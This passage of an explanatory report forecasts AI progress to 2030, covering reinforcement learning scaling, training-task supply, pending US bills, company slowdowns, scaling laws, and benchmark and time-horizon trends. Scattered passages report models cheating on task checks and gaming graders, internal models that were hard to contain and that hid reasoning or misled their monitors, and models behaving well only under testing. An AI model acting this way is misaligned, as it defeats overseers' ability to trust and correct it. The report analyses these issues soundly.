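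If four of the 16 attempts succeed, the average score is 0.25. The training program subtracts this average from each score, which gives the successes +0.75 and the failures −0.25. It then adjusts the model to make the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. The next round starts with the adjusted model.

When every attempt at a problem gets the same score, the model has no differences to learn from, so problems have to be hard but not impossible. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI's newsletter in early 2026, heard that developers want the model to succeed at least 2% to 3% of the time. At a 2% success rate, the chance of at least one success is 28% in 16 attempts and 73% in 64. Once the model solves a problem about 70% of the time, the developer may drop it for harder ones.

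People only have to supply the problems and a way to check the answers, and the model generates the rest of the training data. Epoch AI cites an estimate that DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025, learned to reason by generating trillions of tokens of attempts at human-made problems, which totaled only tens of millions of tokens. That is on the order of 100,000 generated tokens for each human one. With more chips, a developer can generate even more.

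### What more reinforcement learning buys

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that the share of problems a model solves, R, follows an S-shaped curve as the compute for reinforcement learning, C, increases:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

R₀ is the share of problems solved at the start, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. For example, a model that starts at 20%, with a ceiling of 61% and B = 1, would solve about 40% of the problems at C_mid, 57% with ten times as much compute and just under 61% with a hundred times as much.

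They fitted the curve to the first half of a run that took 100,000 chip-hours, and it predicted the second half closely. Most changes to the training method affected how fast the model approached the ceiling, but a few raised the ceiling. For instance, doing the model's last calculation with more precise numbers raised it from 52% to 61%. A larger model also had a higher ceiling. But the run was tiny by frontier standards. It used less than a five-hundredth of Grok 4's compute, assuming its chips were 2.5 times as fast as an H100. The test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems.

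Such curves are less reliable elsewhere. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that how well the curves predicted later results depended on the mix of training problems and the subject of the test. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found regular patterns in the best model size and settings for a given amount of compute, but did not focus on language models.

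Toby Ord (2025) argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that improving a model through reinforcement learning takes a great deal of compute. He compared two charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model, on a mathematics competition. Using 100 times as much compute at inference raised the model's score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. One reason is that an attempt may be thousands of tokens long but yields only a pass or a fail, whereas in pretraining the model learns something from every token.

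Developers could at first scale up reinforcement learning with little extra compute because it used so little to begin with. For R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, reinforcement learning used 3.75% as much compute as pretraining. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much as pretraining, scaling it up tenfold raises total training compute by about 9%. Once it uses as much as pretraining, the same tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thought that Grok 4 had reached this point and that the other leading developers were close.

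Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that Ord's estimate rests on a few points from charts without numbers on one axis. Better methods can also make the curve much steeper. The one Khatri and colleagues recommend has more than twice the slope of an older standard method, though at much smaller scale. Reinforcement learning also lets models do some tasks they could not do before with any amount of inference. The reply accepts that these tasks often need long and costly reasoning, but adds that the price of any given level of ability is falling fast.

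I think Ord is right that the easiest gains are over, but even the pessimistic estimate allows for progress by 2030. If reinforcement learning compute grew 200-fold, as total training compute would from Grok 4 to a 10^29 FLOP run, it would improve the model as much as letting it reason about 14 times as long (the square root of 200). That would be a substantial gain, and better methods would add to it.

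### The supply of tasks

For most practical work, the model needs both a problem and an environment to act in. An environment might be a copy of a spreadsheet program, where the model has to build a table of sales by region, or a folder of code with a bug to fix. Barber and Denain found that a single task usually costs $200 to $2,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as the messaging service Slack can cost $300,000.

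Anthropic reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on training environments in a year. At the usual prices, that would buy 500,000 to 5 million tasks. By one estimate, the compute spent on each task costs about $2,400, which is more than the price of most tasks, so it makes little sense to save money by buying worse ones.

Good tasks are hard to make in large numbers. Models often pass a task's check without doing the work, for example by looking up the finished solution in a later version of the same code, and builders have to revise the check many times to prevent this. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work. Even well-known tasks can be faulty. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (黄 and 王, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming tasks, and that 59.4% of 138 tasks checked had real problems.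 Model developers have also started to test whether the data they buy helps, and to blacklist suppliers whose data is poor.

The suppliers are nonetheless growing fast. Mercor, which hires doctors, lawyers and other experts to write and grade tasks, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*. About 91% came from developers of AI models. In July the company bought Deeptune, which builds training environments (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*). The six largest Chinese developers also spend about $500 million a year with American suppliers, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), though this includes other kinds of data.

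### Whether the skills carry over

Nobody can write an automatic check for a good research question or a sensible business plan. Reinforcement learning helps models produce them only if skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to this work, or if another model can grade the results.

Cheng and colleagues tested the first possibility by training two mid-sized models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming but did not help on every task.

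They also compared how Qwen solved 240 questions before and after the training. Over 16 attempts at a question, it used an average of 3.24 different strategies before the training and 2.66 after. About 13% of its later answers used a strategy that had not appeared in the 16 earlier attempts, though some of these strategies may have been rare before rather than absent. The training seems mostly to have made the model choose certain strategies more often. This helps on new tasks that suit those strategies but hurts on tasks that need a strategy the model has stopped using.

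The same shift can narrow the range of problems a model can solve. After training, the models usually solved more mathematics problems on the first attempt but fewer when they had 1,024 attempts. On a planning task that Qwen could rarely do before training, its success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024.

The experiment used small models trained on a narrow range of problems, and every test had a scoring rule, so it provides little direct evidence about work that nobody can score. Leading developers train on a much wider range of tasks and rely less on skills transferring from one kind of task to another. For work without a clear answer, they can have a model grade the attempts against a list of criteria. But the model in training then learns to produce whatever the grader scores highly, even where the grader is wrong.

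### How a data shortage would look

If data became the limit, models would stop improving with more training, even if developers had spare chips. Results would level off near the top of the S-shaped curve, and only new tasks or better text would raise them again. Developers would then bid up the price of data relative to compute.

There was little sign of this in 2026. OpenAI's projected spending on compute for R&D alone was about $19 billion, many times what Anthropic had discussed spending on environments, and chips were scarce enough that rental prices rose. Spending on data could increase several-fold and still be a small part of a model's cost.

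A data shortage might appear first in particular fields. Models could keep improving at mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, but stall in fields where each check takes a laboratory experiment or hours of an expert's time. Benchmark scores would be slow to show this, because benchmarks mostly cover work that is easy to check.

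## Laws and company decisions that could slow AI

Epoch AI's forecast assumes that regulation and public attitudes will stay roughly as they were in 2025. Both were changing by December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that American voters polled for the news site Transformer wanted the next president to back a slowdown in AI.

Limits on chips or training would make the models of 2030 less capable, while limits on release or use would not change what the models can do but would let fewer people benefit from them.

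### Bills in Congress and California

None of these proposals was law in early December 2026:

| Proposal | Status | What it would limit | Main power |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Revised House bill | Release | The government could block dangerous models after outside evaluation |
| MONITOR Act | Senate bill | Release | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | House discussion draft | Training, use inside companies, release | The government could limit how fast capabilities grow |
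| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced in September | Training and use | A ban on superintelligent AI and a pause in advanced development |
| SB 27 | California state bill | Training and use inside companies | A cap on the share of compute that goes to AI research |

The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee tests of advanced models. Under FRONTIER or MONITOR, a developer could still train a model of any size, but it would be less willing to pay to train one it might not be allowed to sell. Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect write the Trump administration's current approach into law.

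The SAFE AI Act would go further by letting CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models, make companies set and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow or on what goes into developing them. If those limits covered compute, CAISI could hold the largest training run below 10^29 FLOP. Government evaluators would also test models before companies used them internally, and developers would be liable for unintended harm their models did to others.

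If Congress passed the act in July 2027, most of it would take effect 18 months later, in January 2029. By then the largest training run would use about 6×10^28 FLOP, assuming compute grows fourfold a year from Grok 4. The government would almost immediately get emergency powers to stop a model, but only one that poses a "serious and immediate danger", according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

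Congress has been slow to pass AI laws. Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described President Trump as still opposed to regulation. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which should make regulation easier to pass, but overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers. Only one Republican, Celeste Maloy, has signed on to the SAFE AI Act.

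Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits. The Reason article *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) argues that some existing models have these traits. The act would end the growth of training compute in the United States, but it looks unlikely to pass. In November, Casar named a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI as a priority for the next Congress.

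California, New York and Illinois already have laws on AI transparency, safety plans and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier*. These laws mostly require developers to explain their precautions, so they should have little effect on how much compute goes into training.

SB 27, introduced in California in early December, could slow AI progress a lot. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who support the bill, explain in *Analyzing SB 27* that it covers developers that spent over $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year and have trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. From April 2027, these developers could use only a set percentage of their compute for research, including training. For some time after finishing a model, they also could not use it to automate further AI research.

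A fixed limit on the percentage of compute used for research would cause a single delay, after which research compute would grow as fast as before. Suppose a company uses half its compute for research, roughly as OpenAI did in 2025, and the law allows a quarter. If the company's total compute quadruples each year, its research compute returns to its old level in six months. The company could also protect its largest training run by cutting experiments. To slow research for longer, the government would have to keep lowering the percentage, and the bill would let it change the limits over time. Mowshowitz (2026) endorses the bill in *RTFB* and writes that it would have been politically out of reach a year earlier.

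### The White House accord

The Trump administration has relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

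The companies later agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and set dates in January 2027 for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The accord is not binding, and Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

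The accord mainly concerns how companies check and use their models, and sets no limit on chips or training compute. It could still matter if auditors found serious problems, because investors and legislators would have better evidence than company statements. The White House was also considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

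### Chip exports and talks with China

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese developers could still rent Nvidia chips in data centres elsewhere. Since 19 November 2026, chips have needed an American licence to go into data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

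The rule could slow Chinese developers considerably. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses foreign computing power entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The effect depends on how many licences the government grants and how well it enforces the rule. In December, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips allegedly diverted to China through the company Megaspeed. Huang denied knowing about any diversion.

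The rule changes who gets the chips more than how many exist. Chips were so scarce in 2026 that other customers would probably take any that Chinese companies could not rent. The largest training run of 2030 could therefore be just as large, but researchers who depend on Chinese models would have weaker ones. These would include researchers outside China, because Chinese developers make the best models that anyone can download and run.

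Direct talks between the US and Chinese governments have produced little that would slow AI. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. China's account included a call for AI to remain under human control, according to Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both leaders wanted humans involved in every military decision made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements. Such an agreement would restrict only one use of AI, and neither country has agreed to limit chips or training.

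In September the governments also announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. These could help them negotiate limits later, though a limit on training would require each country to check how the other was using its data centres.

### What the companies are doing

Companies can slow AI even when no law requires it. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations because it was unusually good at hacking. These organisations could use it to find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers had a similar model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

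The restriction kept models of this class from the public only until 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. But Bullock (2026) argues in *Congress Should Do Something* that the April announcement changed the American policy debate, especially among officials who had dismissed AI's national security risks.

By November, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their companies could safely release their strongest internal models at all. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) bases this account on more than two dozen sources. They said the models were hard to contain in internal tests, and that some models hid their reasoning or wrote misleading explanations for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others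 wanted to stop training new models.

It is hard to tell from anonymous sources how common these views are, but the companies' public statements are consistent with them. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic had already paused the general release of new frontier models.

Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reports training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The delay matters much less for 2030, because training compute grows only about 17% in six weeks if it grows fourfold a year.

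Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help develop the next ones. Amodei has recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). If a company finished a better model every 90 days, it would always do its research with the previous model under a 90-day wait, but less than a sixth of the time under a 14-day wait.

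Companies would find it easier to slow down together than alone. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *How to pace the US frontier*, 2026). Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has promoted a proposal by the company's chief scientist for industry-wide limits.

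But competitors who agree to offer customers less may break antitrust law. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. A law requiring every company to slow down would largely avoid the problem, because the companies would not have to agree among themselves.

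Critics doubt that companies will support strict laws when it matters. In October, a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers leaked. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release harder to stop. In his November essay, Amodei asked for more, including embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and freedom for states to pass stricter laws in most areas.

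### Holding a model back or not training it

A company that trains a model but doesn't release it has already used the chips and gained the capability. Its staff can use the model to do research, write software or produce training data for the next one. Someone could still steal the model, and it could still cause harm inside the company. If the company never trains the model, it has neither these benefits nor these risks.

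If companies held back their best models for years, AI capabilities could rise as Epoch AI expects while most scientists used much weaker models. At current growth rates, models a year behind the best internal ones would have about a quarter of their training compute, or about a tenth of their effective compute, which also accounts for better methods. Outsiders would also struggle to check Epoch AI's forecast, because they could not test the strongest models.

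Some discoveries made with withheld models would still become public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. Companies could also run withheld models on problems that outside scientists send them, or offer narrower products for science. But their staff would decide which problems get computing time, and a scientist with an unusual idea might never get to try it.

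Holding models back for long enough could also slow training, because it would reduce the revenue that helps pay for the next cluster, even if the unreleased models earned some money through products they helped create.

A pause in training might delay the largest runs by less than the length of the pause. If training compute grew fourfold a year from Grok 4, a one-year pause would delay the first run of 10^29 FLOP from spring 2029 to spring 2030, assuming growth resumed where it had stopped. But if companies kept buying chips during the pause, they would have enough hardware afterwards to skip the intermediate sizes and catch up with the old trend. To lower the compute available in 2030, a government would have to limit chips or data centres, or keep the limits on training in force.

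### Whether limits would do more good than harm

People who want limits argue that developers cannot reliably control the models they already have. A more capable model may also find ways to cheat in reinforcement learning that its developers miss. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". If that is right, testing a model before release may not be enough, because the model could do harm inside the company before the test or behave well only while people are testing it. This is a strong reason to limit training and internal use as well as release.

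Opponents reply that a limit in one country would let another take the lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives this as one reason for calling a pause "infeasible and undesirable", but still supports a slower pace. Lifland and colleagues answer that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which train on the outputs of American models and could steal American companies' methods. This argument holds only while China is behind. Slowing American companies would not stop Chinese developers from closing the gap, so a long American slowdown would probably need either an agreement with China or effective chip controls.

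Limits on AI would also delay discoveries. If AI doubled the speed of research in a field, each year without it would lose a year's worth of progress at the earlier pace. In medicine, some patients would die before a treatment arrived. Supporters of limits can answer that scientists would usually still make the delayed discoveries, but people who lost control of a powerful AI system might never regain it. How much delay is worth accepting depends on how likely that loss of control is, and experts disagree widely about the likelihood.

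Giving scientists supervised access to restricted models would preserve more of the benefits than keeping the models entirely inside companies. Anthropic shared Mythos Preview this way for software security through Project Glasswing. A similar programme for laboratories would have to check users and monitor for misuse, especially in biology, where the knowledge needed to design a treatment can also help someone design a weapon.

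## How capabilities are predicted from compute and algorithms

A developer planning a training run of 10^29 FLOP can estimate fairly closely how well the model will predict the next word of a text. Predicting whether it will be able to find the fault in a climate simulation is much harder. To forecast abilities like this, Epoch AI extrapolates the trend in models' past benchmark scores.

### Scaling laws

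In pretraining, a model reads text and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Its error on one token is −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that really followed. The average error over a large amount of text is the model's loss, L, which falls smoothly as developers use larger models and more data:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable numbers, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text is never perfectly predictable. A and a describe how much the model's limited size adds to the loss and how quickly that addition shrinks as the model grows. B and b do the same for limited data. Training takes about 6ND FLOP, because each parameter requires about two operations per token when the model makes its prediction and about four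 when the training program calculates how to adjust the parameters.

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula to more than 400 training runs in 2022. They found E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. With those values, a typical leading model of 2025 compares with the projected model of 2030 as follows:

| | 10^26 FLOP | 10^29 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 0.9 trillion | 29 trillion |
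| Training tokens (D) | 18 trillion | 580 trillion |
| Loss from limited size (A/N^a) | 0.035 | 0.011 |
| Loss from limited data (B/D^b) | 0.080 | 0.030 |
| Total loss, including E | 1.805 | 1.731 |
| Typical probability given to the right token (e^−L) | 16.4% | 17.7% |

A thousand times as much compute removes 64% of the avoidable loss but only 4% of the total loss. The developer has to increase both model size and training data to get this reduction. If all the extra compute went into a larger model and the data stayed at 18 trillion tokens, the loss would fall only to 1.773, less than half the improvement from increasing both.

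The exact losses the formula predicts are not very reliable. The models in the 2022 study had at most about 16 billion parameters, and a later reanalysis of the same runs gave noticeably different constants. The formula also leaves out reinforcement learning, which now uses a large part of the compute.

### Why lower loss does not tell us which skills appear

Suppose one token in 10,000 is the result of a chemical calculation, and a better model raises the probability it gives to the right result from 1% to 90%. The model has gone from useless to useful at chemical arithmetic, but its average loss has fallen by only 0.00045. The projected fall of 0.074 by 2030 is more than 160 times that size. It could come from many new skills, or mostly from slightly better guesses at common words.

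Long tasks make it harder to see how capabilities depend on compute and algorithms. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish a 50-step task without an error 0.5% of the time. At 99% per step, it will succeed 61% of the time. So a skill can seem to appear suddenly even though accuracy per step has been improving steadily.

Epoch AI accepts that nobody can say how much compute a model will need to start scoring above chance on a test. Once scores start to rise, more scale usually raises them further, but the relationship is loose across models from different developers. On GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science questions, differences in training compute account for less than half of the variation in scores (R² of 0.45). The rest comes from methods, data and other differences between the models.

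### Algorithmic efficiency

If last year's method needed 3×10^25 FLOP to reach some level of performance and this year's needs 10^25, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. Multiplying by this gain gives a run's effective compute, the amount that the older method would have needed to do as well:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Epoch AI usually estimates that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. *From AGI to ASI* calculates that effective compute grows tenfold a year, which implies that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold if physical compute grows fourfold. At these rates, effective compute would grow 100,000-fold to 250,000-fold in five years, while physical compute would grow about 1,000-fold.

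These totals are less precise than they look. An often-cited 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of five to 14 months. Over five years, that interval implies an efficiency gain of between about 20-fold and 4,000-fold.

The measured gain from better algorithms also depends on the scale at which researchers test them. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain an estimated 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. When they removed important inventions one at a time from small models, they could explain less than a tenfold gain. Adding other inventions from the literature brought the total to less than 100-fold. Most of the gain they could eventually explain came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the Transformer, which today's language models use. The Transformer's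 advantage grows with compute.

A small difference in slope can produce this effect. Suppose avoidable loss falls in proportion to C^−0.05 with an old method and C^−0.06 with a new one, and the two are equally good at 10^18 FLOP. To match the new method at compute C, the old one needs (C ÷ 10^18)^0.2 times as much compute. That is 10 times as much at 10^23 FLOP and 100 times as much at 10^28. Part of the apparent progress in methods therefore comes from growth in compute, which increases the advantage of a method that already exists.

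This partly supports Epoch AI's claim that compute drives progress. The Transformer would have done little for a laboratory with small machines, and researchers usually need large experiments to learn which ideas work at scale. If compute growth slowed, efficiency gains would probably slow too, as the formula for time horizons under a compute slowdown assumes. But the evidence does not show that more compute automatically produces better algorithms. Somebody still had to invent the Transformer, and a different invention might help small models as much as large ones.

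### Extending a benchmark score

Epoch AI's method for a single benchmark is simple. The analysts choose a test on which models have already begun to improve, keep only the scores that set a new record, and rescale them so that guessing counts as 0% and a perfect score as 100%:

rescaled score = (raw score − chance score) ÷ (1 − chance score)

They then fit the records by date with an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly at first, fastest in the middle and slowly again near the top. If s is the rescaled score, ln(s ÷ (1 − s)) follows a straight line through time, so they can extend the curve by extending that line.

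In an invented example, the record on a test with four choices per question rises from 50% to 77.5% in a year. Chance is 25%, so the rescaled scores are 33% and 70%. On the straight-line scale these are −0.71 and 0.85, a rise of 1.56. A rescaled score of 95% is 2.94 on that scale, another 2.10 higher. At the same rate, the record would take about 1.35 more years (2.10 ÷ 1.56) to reach it.

Small scoring errors change the predicted date a lot when there are only a few records. If the second score had been 65%, the forecast would be 1.75 years, and at 75% it would be about one year. Scores on a faulty test may never reach the target. If the answer key is wrong for one question in ten, even a perfect model will score around 90%.

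This fit does not include compute as a variable. The curve reflects the growth in chips, data and methods over the period the records cover, and extending it assumes that this growth continues at the same pace. If compute growth halved next year, the forecast of 1.35 years would not change. Anyone who expects a slowdown has to adjust the forecast by hand, and if progress slowed in proportion, 1.35 years would become 2.7. The benchmark forecasts in *AI in 2030* therefore depend on its forecasts of inputs only through this unstated assumption of continued growth.

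### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, which is too short to show a long-term trend. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines over three dozen benchmarks into one scale and requires at least four scores for each model.

The joining works through overlap. Suppose model A took only an old test, model C only a new one, and model B took both. B's results show how much harder the new test is, so the analysts can compare A with C. For each benchmark they fit a curve of roughly this form:

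expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k × (ability − difficulty)))

Here k measures how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. Epoch AI estimates every model's ability and every test's difficulty together, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (2025) scores 150. Because the scale is arbitrary, only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI intends a ten-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

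The record has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Among models without reasoning, it rose by 6 points a year. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in late October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place, while Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 stood at 166. The fitted trend gives 167 for that date, with a 90% interval from 164 to 173, so progress was close to the trend.

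Single scores are less certain than a ranking suggests. Claude Fable 5, which held the record in June, had a 90% interval of 159 to 166. Scores can also shift as new results come in. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gave a score of 164 for Fable 5.1, two points below its October score. Lee also found that Astra's overall score of 166 hid a difference between mathematics tests, where it scored 170, and software tests, where it scored 164.

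Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for acceleration in four measures of AI capabilities. Three accelerated, and for these, later results were best predicted by fitting one straight line to reasoning models and another to the rest. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. It came from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks in which a model gets five attempts and no outside tools. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning is easiest to use, so progress elsewhere may well have been slower.

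The index also provides a good test of the claim about compute. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, built on the same base, less than a month later. V3 scored 133.1 and R1 scored 139.7. That 6.6-point gain was more than a year's progress at the old rate, and it came mainly from reinforcement learning, which needed very little compute compared with the original training. R1 also uses more compute at inference, but a new method made that extra compute useful, and extrapolating the trend in training compute would not have predicted that method.

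Progress at Anthropic may have sped up again. METR estimated that scores on AECI, the company's own index, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but the cause is uncertain, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

The ECI needs a steady supply of hard tests. Going from 97% to 99% on a benchmark takes about as much extra ability as going from 50% to 75%, but on a test of 100 questions it means only two more correct answers. Without harder tests, the index would become unreliable for the best models first.

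### Time horizons

METR's time horizon has a more concrete unit. METR pays skilled people to do software, machine-learning and security tasks and records how long they take. Models then attempt the same tasks, usually six times each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the analysts fit a curve to the results, which can take this form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

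A model's chance of completing a task depends on the time a person needs for it (t), the model's horizon (h), and how quickly success falls as tasks get longer (k). The chance is 50% when t equals h. A model with a long horizon can still be unreliable on ordinary work. With k = 1, for example, a model with a 40-hour horizon would succeed on 80% of ten-hour tasks, but it would reach 99% only on tasks of about 24 minutes.

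The horizon measures how difficult tasks are, and models usually finish them much faster than people do. A model also doesn't have a 50% chance of solving every task as long as its horizon. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and solved the rest some of the time.

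METR (2026) estimated in January that the horizon had doubled every 196.5 days over the whole record, and every 130.8 days since 2023. The faster rate agrees well with the ECI. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points roughly matched one doubling of the horizon, so a gain of 14 points a year implies a doubling about every 130 days.

By spring 2026, METR was running out of hard tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* points out that only five of its 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, and METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above that length. With five tasks, one extra success raises the success rate by 20 percentage points. Estimates also depended on how METR scored cheating. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a horizon of about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.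 METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

Time horizon estimates depend more on the choice of analysis when few tasks are hard enough to test the newest models. METR (2026) found that correcting one modelling mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of older models by less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those times as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that affects all models equally doesn't change the growth rate.

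A bigger problem for the trend is that task length is an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks which take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as those which take 30 minutes. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily again. Once a model can do the two-minute tasks, a small improvement therefore lets it do many of the 30-minute ones, and its horizon jumps. The leading model's horizon was 4 minutes in March 2024, so this unevenness probably explains some of the rapid growth that followed.

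METR responded to the shortage with a new set of longer, more open-ended tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. METR has to estimate how long many of the longest tasks take a person, which adds a new source of error.

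The next table shows how long a 40-hour horizon in November 2026 would become by November 2030 at each of the three rates, counting 2,000 hours as a year's work.

| Doubling time | Growth in four years | Horizon in November 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 196.5 days | 170-fold | 3.5 years of work |
| 130.8 days | 2,300-fold | 46 years of work |
| 3.6 months | 10,000-fold | 200 years of work |

Even at the slowest rate, models could complete about half of software projects that would take a person several years. The other two results have no clear meaning, because nobody could time a person on a 46-year task, and a team would divide work of that size into shorter pieces. METR already excludes large jobs that are just many small ones added together, so very long tasks that qualify may be rare.

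### Whether scaling has "hit a wall"

In its most drastic sense, the claim that scaling has hit a wall means that the scaling laws have broken down, so that more compute no longer lowers the loss as predicted. Epoch AI found little public evidence for this in 2025. But developers rarely publish the losses of their best models, so outsiders would be slow to notice a breakdown.

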